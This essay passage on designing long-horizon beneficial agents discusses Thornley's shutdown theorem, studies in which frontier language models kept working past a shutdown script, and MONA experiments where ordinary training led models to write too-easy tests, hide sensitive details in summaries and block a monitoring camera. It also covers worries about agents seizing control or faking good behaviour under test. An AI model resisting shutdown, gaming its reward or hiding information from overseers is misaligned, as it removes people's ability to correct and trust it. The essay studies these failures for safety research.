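If people can see that an agent is manipulating them, they can try to switch it off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether we can design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. One of his theorems connects this problem to the agent's patience.

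He represents what happens to an agent by a list of numbers for how far it achieves its goals at each step. If someone presses the button, the list ends in "shutdown". The theorem assumes that:

- whether the agent prefers one outcome to another doesn't depend on what else is available;
- the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same numbers and the same time of shutdown;
- for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent;
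- its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z;
- it is at least slightly patient, so it sometimes accepts less now to get more later.

Thornley illustrates the argument with an agent whose goal is to discover facts. He thinks a useful agent should be patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first. It therefore prefers the history ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Suppose it is also indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, since the extra step brings no facts. By transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it would give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent someone from shutting it down at the second.

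An agent with a discount factor γ would give up almost $101\gamma$ facts for this, which is about 50 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A more patient agent will give up more. In other cases, the theorem implies that the agent will give something up to have the button pressed, because it prefers what happens after shutdown.

A benevolent agent could have either motive. Suppose a school plans to switch off the tutor ten steps from now. The student earns 2 points a step while the tutor is running, and the table shows how much the tutor gains by preventing the shutdown.

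| What the tutor's reward counts after shutdown | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0 | 181 | 1,980 |
| The student at 1.8 points a step | 0.7 | 18 | 198 |
| The student at 2.2 points a step | −0.7 | −18 | −198 |

In the first row, the designer ends the reward when the tutor stops running, although the student's life goes on. Counting her later flourishing as well removes most of the tutor's incentive to keep itself running. The remaining incentive depends on whether the tutor expects her to do better or worse without it, and a more patient tutor gives even a small difference more weight.

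The tutor's estimate is least reliable when people most need to correct the tutor. Suppose the school notices that the tutor is persuading the student to want less and replaces it with one that teaches. Her reported score falls from 3 to 2, so the correction is a loss under the old tutor's Φ.

A designer could try to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure the dislike was general enough, because an agent can also avoid shutdown by hiding its behaviour, making promises or building a decoy button. The dislike might also be too weak. If the first row of the table applies, a 50-point penalty would deter a tutor with γ = 0.97 but not one with γ = 0.98.

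Making the agent impatient has a drawback too, because an agent that won't sacrifice anything now for later is of little use. Thornley thinks impatience might still work if people could ensure that the agent always loses more than it gains by interfering. He has also explored giving up the third assumption, so that the agent has no preference between being shut down early and late but isn't exactly indifferent either. It could then prefer five facts to four when the shutdown time is the same, without being willing to give anything up to change that time. Similarly, the woman who couldn't rank life as a cellist against life as a nurse still couldn't when one of the salaries was slightly higher.

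### Tests of shutdown

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave 13 language models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

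In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) finds this unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When Schlatter and colleagues added that the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the team explained how to comply, and also when it explained the reason for the shutdown.

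Thorstad argues that one study of one harmless task is weak evidence about catastrophes. That seems right, but the study is still evidence that a model can resist shutdown because it has a task to finish. The study doesn't test Thornley's theorem, because the researchers didn't vary how patient the models were. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authorised scope don't isolate the effect of horizon either. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical agents with different values of γ and measure how much reward each gives up to stay switched on.

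### A ban on long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose that governments act before better tests exist, by forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. Long-term planning agents are systems designed to choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long horizon.

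Their main concern is an agent that people control by giving or withholding reward. If the agent could secure its reward permanently by taking control itself, a long horizon would give it a strong incentive to do so. They also argue that testing can't establish that a very capable agent is safe. An agent that recognises the test may behave well until it has a real opportunity to take control, and giving it one during the test would be dangerous.

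An agent that maximises flourishing with γ close to 1 is a clear example of what they want to forbid. Benevolence doesn't exempt it, since the clinic agent and the persuasive tutor both have benevolent aims. But regulators would find it hard to decide which other agents to forbid. A discount factor doesn't show how far ahead an agent looks unless the length of a step is known, and a language model trained with γ = 1 may still get no reward for anything that happens after its response. Regulators would need to look at what the reward covers and how well the system plans, as well as at the discount factor.

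A ban would also have a downside, because teaching a child, preventing disease and managing a forest all take years, and a more patient agent might do them better. The case for a ban depends on how capable the agent is and whether people can limit its plans in some other way.

### Temperance as a safeguard

Berberich and Diepold suggested that virtue itself could provide the limit. They argued that a machine with the virtues of temperance and friendship to humans wouldn't pose a control problem, because it wouldn't want to improve itself without end. A temperate person stops eating after a good meal without needing a reason to, and a temperate clinic agent would likewise stop seeking control once it had enough.

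The formula for maximising flourishing doesn't set any level as enough, so the designer has to add one, for example by capping Φ. If the tutor's reward can't exceed 2 points a step, the student's reported 3 counts as 2. Persuasion then takes longer than teaching and yields no more reward per step, so the tutor never chooses it. A cap of 2.5 only raises the discount factor above which the tutor chooses persuasion, from 0.980 to about 0.989. To set the cap correctly, the designer must already know how well the student could do with honest help.

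A capped agent may still want power to protect the reward it already gets. Suppose the tutor earns the full 2 points a step, but at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that it will permanently stop earning points. Removing that risk is worth about 1.6 points at γ = 0.9 and 100 points at γ = 0.99. If the risk comes from a head teacher who might change the tutor's instructions, a patient tutor has a strong reason to limit her authority.

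Turner proposed a more explicit form of restraint called attainable utility preservation. The agent is rewarded for its task but penalised for changing its ability to do other tasks. The clinic agent would lose points for taking over the budget, because the budget would let it do many things besides treating patients. Turner found that even when the penalty was based on randomly chosen tasks, agents in simple simulated worlds were cautious but effective. The method also worked in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. He doesn't claim that it reliably prevents agents from seeking power. The designer still has to choose the size of the penalty, and a more patient agent may need a larger one.

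### Counting the student's autonomy

A reward could also depend on how much control people keep over their own lives. If the designer subtracts more than 1 point per step when the tutor has talked the student out of her own aims, persuasion scores less than teaching at every γ. But the tutor needs a way to tell persuasion from legitimate teaching, which also changes what people want. The student's report may not help, since someone who changed her mind under pressure can sincerely believe she decided freely.

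One alternative is to reward the tutor for increasing the student's power instead of her satisfaction. Turner and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which agents that maximised a person's control over what happens next behaved helpfully, while agents that minimised it became adversaries. A student who has learned algebra can pursue more goals than one who has learned not to want it, even if the student who doesn't want it is happier. A reward based on power would therefore favour teaching, and the tutor wouldn't need to know which goals the student will choose.

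Eudaimonists would accept this only as part of Φ. People often flourish by giving up options, as when they marry, have children or devote themselves to the violin. An agent that maximised the student's options would discourage her from committing to anything.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the long view but move it from the agent to its overseer. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". At each step, the overseer judges how useful the agent's action is likely to be in the long run, and this judgement forms part of the immediate reward. Training then strengthens each action according to that reward alone and ignores what the agent earns later. In simplified notation, the agent maximises

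$$r(s_t,a_t) + A(s_t,a_t) \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \sum_{k\geq 0}\gamma^{k}\,r(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})$$

where $A$ is the overseer's approval. Suppose an experienced teacher gives the tutor 2.5 points of approval for starting a lesson, 1 for answering a question and nothing for telling the student that the subject is pointless. Answering also earns its usual 1 point, which makes 2 in total, so the tutor starts the lesson because that earns the most now. The 3 points a step that the student would report later never count in favour of persuading her.

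Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where ordinary reinforcement learning encouraged agents to cheat over several steps. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. In another, a model had to summarise loan applications without sensitive details, then make decisions from the summaries. Ordinary training led it to hide those details in the summaries. The last was a grid world where an agent could block a camera that was meant to stop it from moving too many boxes. MONA prevented the cheating in all three settings without requiring the overseer to be able to detect it.

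These experiments were small, the researchers knew what the multi-step cheating would look like, and none involved changing a person's wants. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A tutor could flatter the overseer or give an answer that only looks like good teaching. And if the overseer bases approval on how earlier students rated their lives, ratings from students whom the tutor talked out of learning may lead it to approve of such persuasion.

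The main drawback of MONA is that the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can recognise in advance. Suppose an exercise would teach the student in five steps instead of ten, but no teacher would expect it to work. A tutor trained in the ordinary way might discover the exercise because it is rewarded for later results, but one trained with MONA would not. The MONA tutor can therefore plan only about as far ahead as the people who approve its lessons.

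## Setting an objective when the theory of the good may be wrong

The designer who writes Φ can be wrong about what flourishing is, just as a teacher who approves each of a tutor's lessons can be wrong about what a good education is. The longer the agent's horizon, the more harm the mistake does. Suppose that in 1900 the trustees of a school fund used an agent to spend its income, and believed that girls flourish by preparing for marriage. An agent with a one-year horizon would pay for cookery lessons, and the trustees could reconsider the next year. An agent with a hundred-year horizon would build a college of housekeeping and train staff for it. In 1970 it would still be filling the college, even if the trustees' granddaughters wanted to study something else.

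The time that an agent with a fixed Φ spends in error grows faster than the horizon. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the people responsible for the fund will give up the belief behind Φ. Over ten years, the agent will spend an average of about 0.4 years acting on a belief they have abandoned. Over a hundred years, the average is about 37 years, more than eighty times as long.

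Theories of well-being may also disagree more in the future than they do now. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) observe that hedonist, desire and objective list theories mostly agree about how to help people today, because money, education and health are useful on all three. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds might fill the world with blissful beings that have no friends and know nothing. A hedonist could think this ideal, while an objective list theorist could think it nearly worthless. An agent's first decade of good results is therefore weak evidence that its Φ is safe to follow for a thousand years.

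### The narrow target

In an essay for *Better Futures*, a series from the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that few of the futures open to humanity come close to the best. On their scale, extinction has a value of 0 and a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A future is "mostly great" if its value is at least 0.5, meaning it is at least as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

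They think a future that looks wonderful could easily fall short of this. Their "common-sense utopia" has a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace, with nature restored. Its people might still mistreat digital minds, ban the most valuable experiences, or use up resources too quickly because they discount the future. Suppose a resource can give either 100 points of flourishing now or 2 points a year for 1,000 years. With a yearly γ of 0.97, the slow plan has a discounted value of only about 67 points, so people use the resource at once and get a twentieth of the flourishing they could have had.

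Moorhouse and MacAskill model a future's value as the product of independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1, to show how one flaw can greatly reduce that value. If four factors are 0.9 and one is 0.1, their average is 0.74 but their product is below 0.07. With five random factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03. The best feasible future, by their definition, has a value of about 0.64, and only about 0.6 per cent of futures reach half of that.

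This result depends heavily on multiplying the five factors. If we average them instead, about 62 per cent of futures are mostly great. The model therefore illustrates how the target could be narrow, but can't show that the target is narrow without a reason to think that failure in one respect spoils success in the others.

Their other argument, which doesn't need the product, covers two kinds of moral view. On the first, value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on such a view an ideal society confined to the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of what is possible. On the second, value has an upper limit. If a view of this kind applies separate, equal limits to good and bad things, and one happy solar system gets more than halfway to the limit for good, then one solar system of misery gets more than halfway to the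 limit for bad. Even a universe full of good lives would then fail to be mostly great if it contained that one miserable system.

The only kind of view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find easy to satisfy subtracts the bad from the good before applying an upper limit on value, and counts only the difference humanity makes. They consider it implausible because it implies that if a million galaxies of good lives exactly offset a million galaxies of bad ones, adding a single happy solar system would raise the total from the level of extinction to that of a utopia.

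The argument assumes that the correct moral view can compare any two uncertain futures and rank them consistently. Anyone who thinks some goods can't be compared will reject this assumption. The argument also assumes that nobody makes a serious effort to find out what is best and bring it about. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) stresses that a narrow target can still be likely to be hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them.

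*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, objects that the product model leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. If such futures are likely, increasing humanity's power could do harm. The model does omit these futures, though Moorhouse and MacAskill consider them elsewhere in their essay. Letting the factors fall below zero wouldn't fix the model, because the product of two negative factors is positive.

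Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a more general objection, directed at a theory MacAskill proposed later. That theory, set out in Forethought's *The Saturation View*, holds that total achievable value has an upper limit because there is only so much variety of experience to realise. Cosmos Institute replies that no theorist can work out the best future in advance, because people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results, and those who will make the discoveries haven't been born yet. If that is right, it counts against any Φ that nobody can revise.

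### A fixed reward

In the simplest design, the designer picks a theory, writes it down as the reward Φ, trains the agent and leaves Φ alone. People can inspect Φ, and it doesn't change without their noticing. But the agent can't count moral learning as an improvement. If the fund's trustees explain in 1970 why the old view of girls was wrong, the agent learns something about the trustees but keeps filling the college. A patient agent may also resist attempts to replace Φ.

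According to Cosmos Institute, the view that only total well-being matters implies that we should fill the universe with copies of whichever life scores best. MacAskill finds the arguments for this view fairly strong but can't accept the conclusion, which is partly why he developed the newer theory. A designer who had already given an agent total well-being as its Φ might soon regret the choice too, but the agent would go on making copies.

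The designer could end the agent's planning horizon every ten years and review Φ then. That would limit the damage from an error in Φ, but the agent would neglect any project whose benefits take more than ten years to arrive.

### A reward the agent can revise

In BridgeWorld, experience changed the virtues of Stenseke's agents while their e-type, the goal behind their reward, stayed fixed. A designer could let the goal change too. The agent would act on its current Φ, gather evidence and arguments, consider a replacement, and adopt it if it passed some test.

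A suitable test for changing the reward is hard to find. Suppose the school fund's agent earns 10 points a year under the 1900 reward. A new reward counts girls as flourishing when they study what they choose, and the best policy under it earns 12 points a year by the new standard but only 4 by the old. If the agent judges the change by its old standard, it refuses, because it would lose 6 points a year. If it judges each candidate reward by the score it would earn under that reward, it accepts the new one, but it would prefer an easier one that counts every girl who turns up as flourishing.

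The agent could instead make small revisions whenever the evidence seems to support them, but then errors can accumulate. If each yearly revision moves the weight on friendship up or down by one percentage point at random, the weight will typically be about 10 points from its starting value after a century, even though nobody decided on a change that large. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society could miss a great deal of moral progress if it preserves the values of the early 21st century, but could drift towards something worthless if it lets its values change freely.

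### Several theories at once

A designer who doubts every theory can give each of several theories a probability, called a credence. She scores every option by each theory, multiplies each score by her credence in that theory, and adds up the results for each option. The agent then chooses the option with the highest total.

This works only if the scores are on a common scale. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, note that moral theories typically lack one, so the combined reward depends on how the designer scales each theory. The works they cite on this problem include Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning under Moral Uncertainty* (2021).

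Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three theories, each with a credence of one third. The theories differ in whether they put limits on how good or bad a future can be.

| Future | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

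On this scale, the common-sense utopia has an average value of about 0.53. An agent that could have it for certain would therefore turn down a gamble with a 45 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 55 per cent chance of extinction.

But the scale assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same under all three theories. We could equally assume that the difference between the worst future and the best is the same. To do this, we divide each column by its range (2, 2 and 10,001), which leaves each theory's ranking unchanged. This change of units alone makes the agent take the gamble, because the utopia is now worth only 40 per cent as much as the best future on average.

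Moorhouse and MacAskill reject both scales because both depend on the size of the universe. When astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe was far larger than they had thought, someone using the first scale would have had to cut the influence of the theory without limits to less than a billionth. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible to equalise how widely each theory's values vary across possible futures, or to compare the theories in pairs. These two methods can also disagree. In one example, a cautious option gives a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, while a bolder one gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. Equalising the variation slightly favours the cautious option, while the pairwise method strongly favours the bolder one.

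Voting avoids the need for a common scale. Each theory gets votes in proportion to its credence, all cast for the option it ranks highest. The utopia then beats the 45 per cent gamble by two votes to one, whatever the units. But a simple vote ignores how much better one option is than the other on each theory. The utopia would still win if the gamble had a 79 per cent chance of success, even though it would be only slightly better on the two theories with limits (0.80 to 0.79) and far worse on the theory without limits (0.0001 to 0.79).

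### Theories with different discount factors

Theories that disagree about the future are especially hard to combine. Suppose a designer has 99 per cent credence in a theory with γ = 0.9 and 1 per cent in one with γ = 0.999, and that both assign the same rewards. At a delay of $k$ steps, the combined weight on a reward is

$$0.99 \times 0.9^{k} + 0.01 \times 0.999^{k}$$

| Delay in steps | Weight from the impatient theory | Weight from the patient theory | Patient theory's share |
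|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.0098 | 8% |
| 45 | 0.0086 | 0.0096 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0090 | 99.7% |

From step 45 onwards, the theory that the designer considers almost certainly wrong has more influence than the other. The designer could rescale the theories so that an endless stream of equal rewards has the same value on both, but this only delays the crossover to step 89. As long as the designer gives it any credence above zero, the theory that discounts future rewards least eventually outweighs the others in the sum.

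This matters even though step 100 has almost no weight under the impatient theory, because the patient theory can also require sacrifices now. Consider a plan that loses 5 points today and gains 1 point at every step from step 100 onwards. The plan is worth about −5 under the impatient theory and about 900 under the patient one. The weighted total is about +4, so the agent accepts the plan even though the designer believes it has a 99 per cent chance of being a mistake.

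An agent that is uncertain about the hazard of extinction could stay consistent by learning from its own survival, but the passage of time isn't evidence that the patient moral theory is true. An agent that starts each day with the same credences of 99 and 1 per cent will plan to make sacrifices later, then change its mind when the time comes.

### Letting people settle the question

An agent could also treat Φ as unknown and people's judgements as evidence about it. It would start with several candidates for Φ, favour actions that do reasonably well on all of them, put off decisions that are hard to reverse, and update its credences as people reflect and correct it.

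Here patience helps. Suppose the school fund has to choose between two buildings, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The right building yields 10 points a year for ever and the wrong one yields nothing, so building now is worth an average of 5 points a year. Renting rooms yields 3 points a year on either theory. If the town needs ten years to find the right answer, renting first and building later is better when

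$$3 + 7\gamma^{10} > 5$$

This requires a yearly discount factor γ above about 0.88, or above about 0.988 if the town needs a century. An agent that gives the distant future little weight has less reason to wait for moral advice.

MacAskill favours something similar for society as a whole. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he says we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He wants society to aim for "viatopia", a state in which it can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. In a viatopia, the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can thrive, many futures remain possible, and people make major decisions through careful reflection.

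The forum post on *Better Futures* points out that such a plan assumes reflection leads people to correct moral views. If the town's debate has only a 70 per cent chance of finding the right building, waiting ten years is worthwhile only if the agent's γ is above about 0.93. If the chance is 50 per cent, waiting is never worthwhile. The agent could also steer the debate, perhaps towards the building that is easier to run. If the true theory isn't among the agent's candidates, more evidence may only make it confident in a false one.

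Keeping options open also favours some moral views over others, because an agent that asks for more time to decide still needs a rule for what to do in the meantime. Some environmentalists might want most of the universe left as an eternal nature reserve, while others would see each barren planet as a place where people could have flourished. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that there is often no safe option that guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable views.

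### Keeping the virtues separate

Ghasemi and Crowley propose giving the agent a separate reward for each virtue instead of compressing moral considerations into one number. Each policy then has a list of returns. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every virtue and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto set.

Suppose three policies score (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4) for honesty and kindness. None dominates another, so all three are in the Pareto set. But no weighted average ranks the balanced policy highest. With equal weights it scores 4 and the others score 5, and any other weights favour one of the lopsided policies even more. An agent that keeps the scores separate can choose the balanced policy by requiring at least 3 for each virtue. Tossing a coin between the lopsided policies would give an average of 5 for each virtue,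 but the agent would be either cruel or dishonest to anyone who dealt with it.

Ghasemi and Crowley also want designers to revise virtues as norms change. They build on affinity-based learning, which penalises an agent for straying from preferred habits, and suggest making those habits updateable. Agents could learn some of these habits from imperfect human examples. They also look beyond the usual Western theories, asking for instance when an agent should follow the Daoist idea of *wu-wei* by preferring low-impact, reversible actions. Such a preference would suit an agent that might be wrong about the good.

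One proposed test of whether a virtue has taken hold is to measure how often the agent shows it, change the agent's incentives or partners, measure again, and divide the new score by the old one. If an agent goes from being honest 90 per cent of the time to 60 per cent, its retention is 0.67. But an agent that is honest 10 per cent of the time before and after has a retention of 1, so the ratio means little without the original score.

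Their workshop paper reports no new experiments and relies on evidence from earlier work, chiefly the agent trained on a version of *Papers, Please*, which chose the virtuous action more often as the penalty for straying grew. That result shows that designers can instil a chosen habit in a simple world, but not that separate virtues protect anyone from a mistaken moral theory.

### Revisable constitutions and chosen aims

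Laukkonen and colleagues apply similar ideas to language models. They compare writing human flourishing into a static reward function to drafting an incomplete contract, because nobody can specify in advance what people will value in every situation. They favour training methods that treat traits such as honesty and helpfulness as separate objectives. They also favour reward models that can represent a conflict between honesty and comfort, or between guidance and autonomy.

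Laukkonen and colleagues also want the principles behind a model to be public and open to revision, with numbered versions that people can compare. OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution of about 80 pages that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 are early examples. Laukkonen and colleagues would go further and state which aspects of well-being a model should support and how it should balance rival ideas of a good life. They recognise a tension between keeping a model's values flexible enough to follow moral progress and keeping them stable enough that people with bad intentions can't talk it out of them.

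Within safety limits, users and communities would choose the aims. One user could choose a model that follows instructions, and another could authorise a model to hold her to her long-term goals when she is tempted to abandon them. Laukkonen and colleagues call the second arrangement consented guidance, and contrast it with a company imposing such goals on her. Independent organisations could sell packages of values to add to a general model, so that users wouldn't have to write everything themselves.

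Like Ghasemi and Crowley's, this is a position paper with no experiments, but it cites relevant work by others. Sorensen and colleagues found that standard alignment training made models' answers less varied and less like the spread of human answers, which supports the worry about imposing one set of values. In another project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people to help draft a constitution, then used it to train a model. The model showed less social bias and performed equally well on standard tests. This suggests that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but the project didn't measure whether users' lives went better.

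Someone must still set the trade-offs. Ghasemi and Crowley accept that the Pareto set doesn't determine which policy to use, and they ask whether standard reinforcement learning will always force designers back to a single number. Laukkonen and colleagues concede that when values fundamentally conflict, designing an AI becomes "an inescapable exercise in normative choice". In its consultation on the Model Spec, for example, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of the document they disagreed with, but rejected some of their proposals because it considered them too risky.

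Letting users choose moves the decision closer to the people it affects, but the user is not always the person affected. For example, a parent would buy the homeschooling package that Laukkonen and colleagues imagine, and would decide how its tutor balances obedience against curiosity in a child who had no say. The child could change the settings when she grew up, but by then the tutor would have helped form her judgement about which settings to choose.
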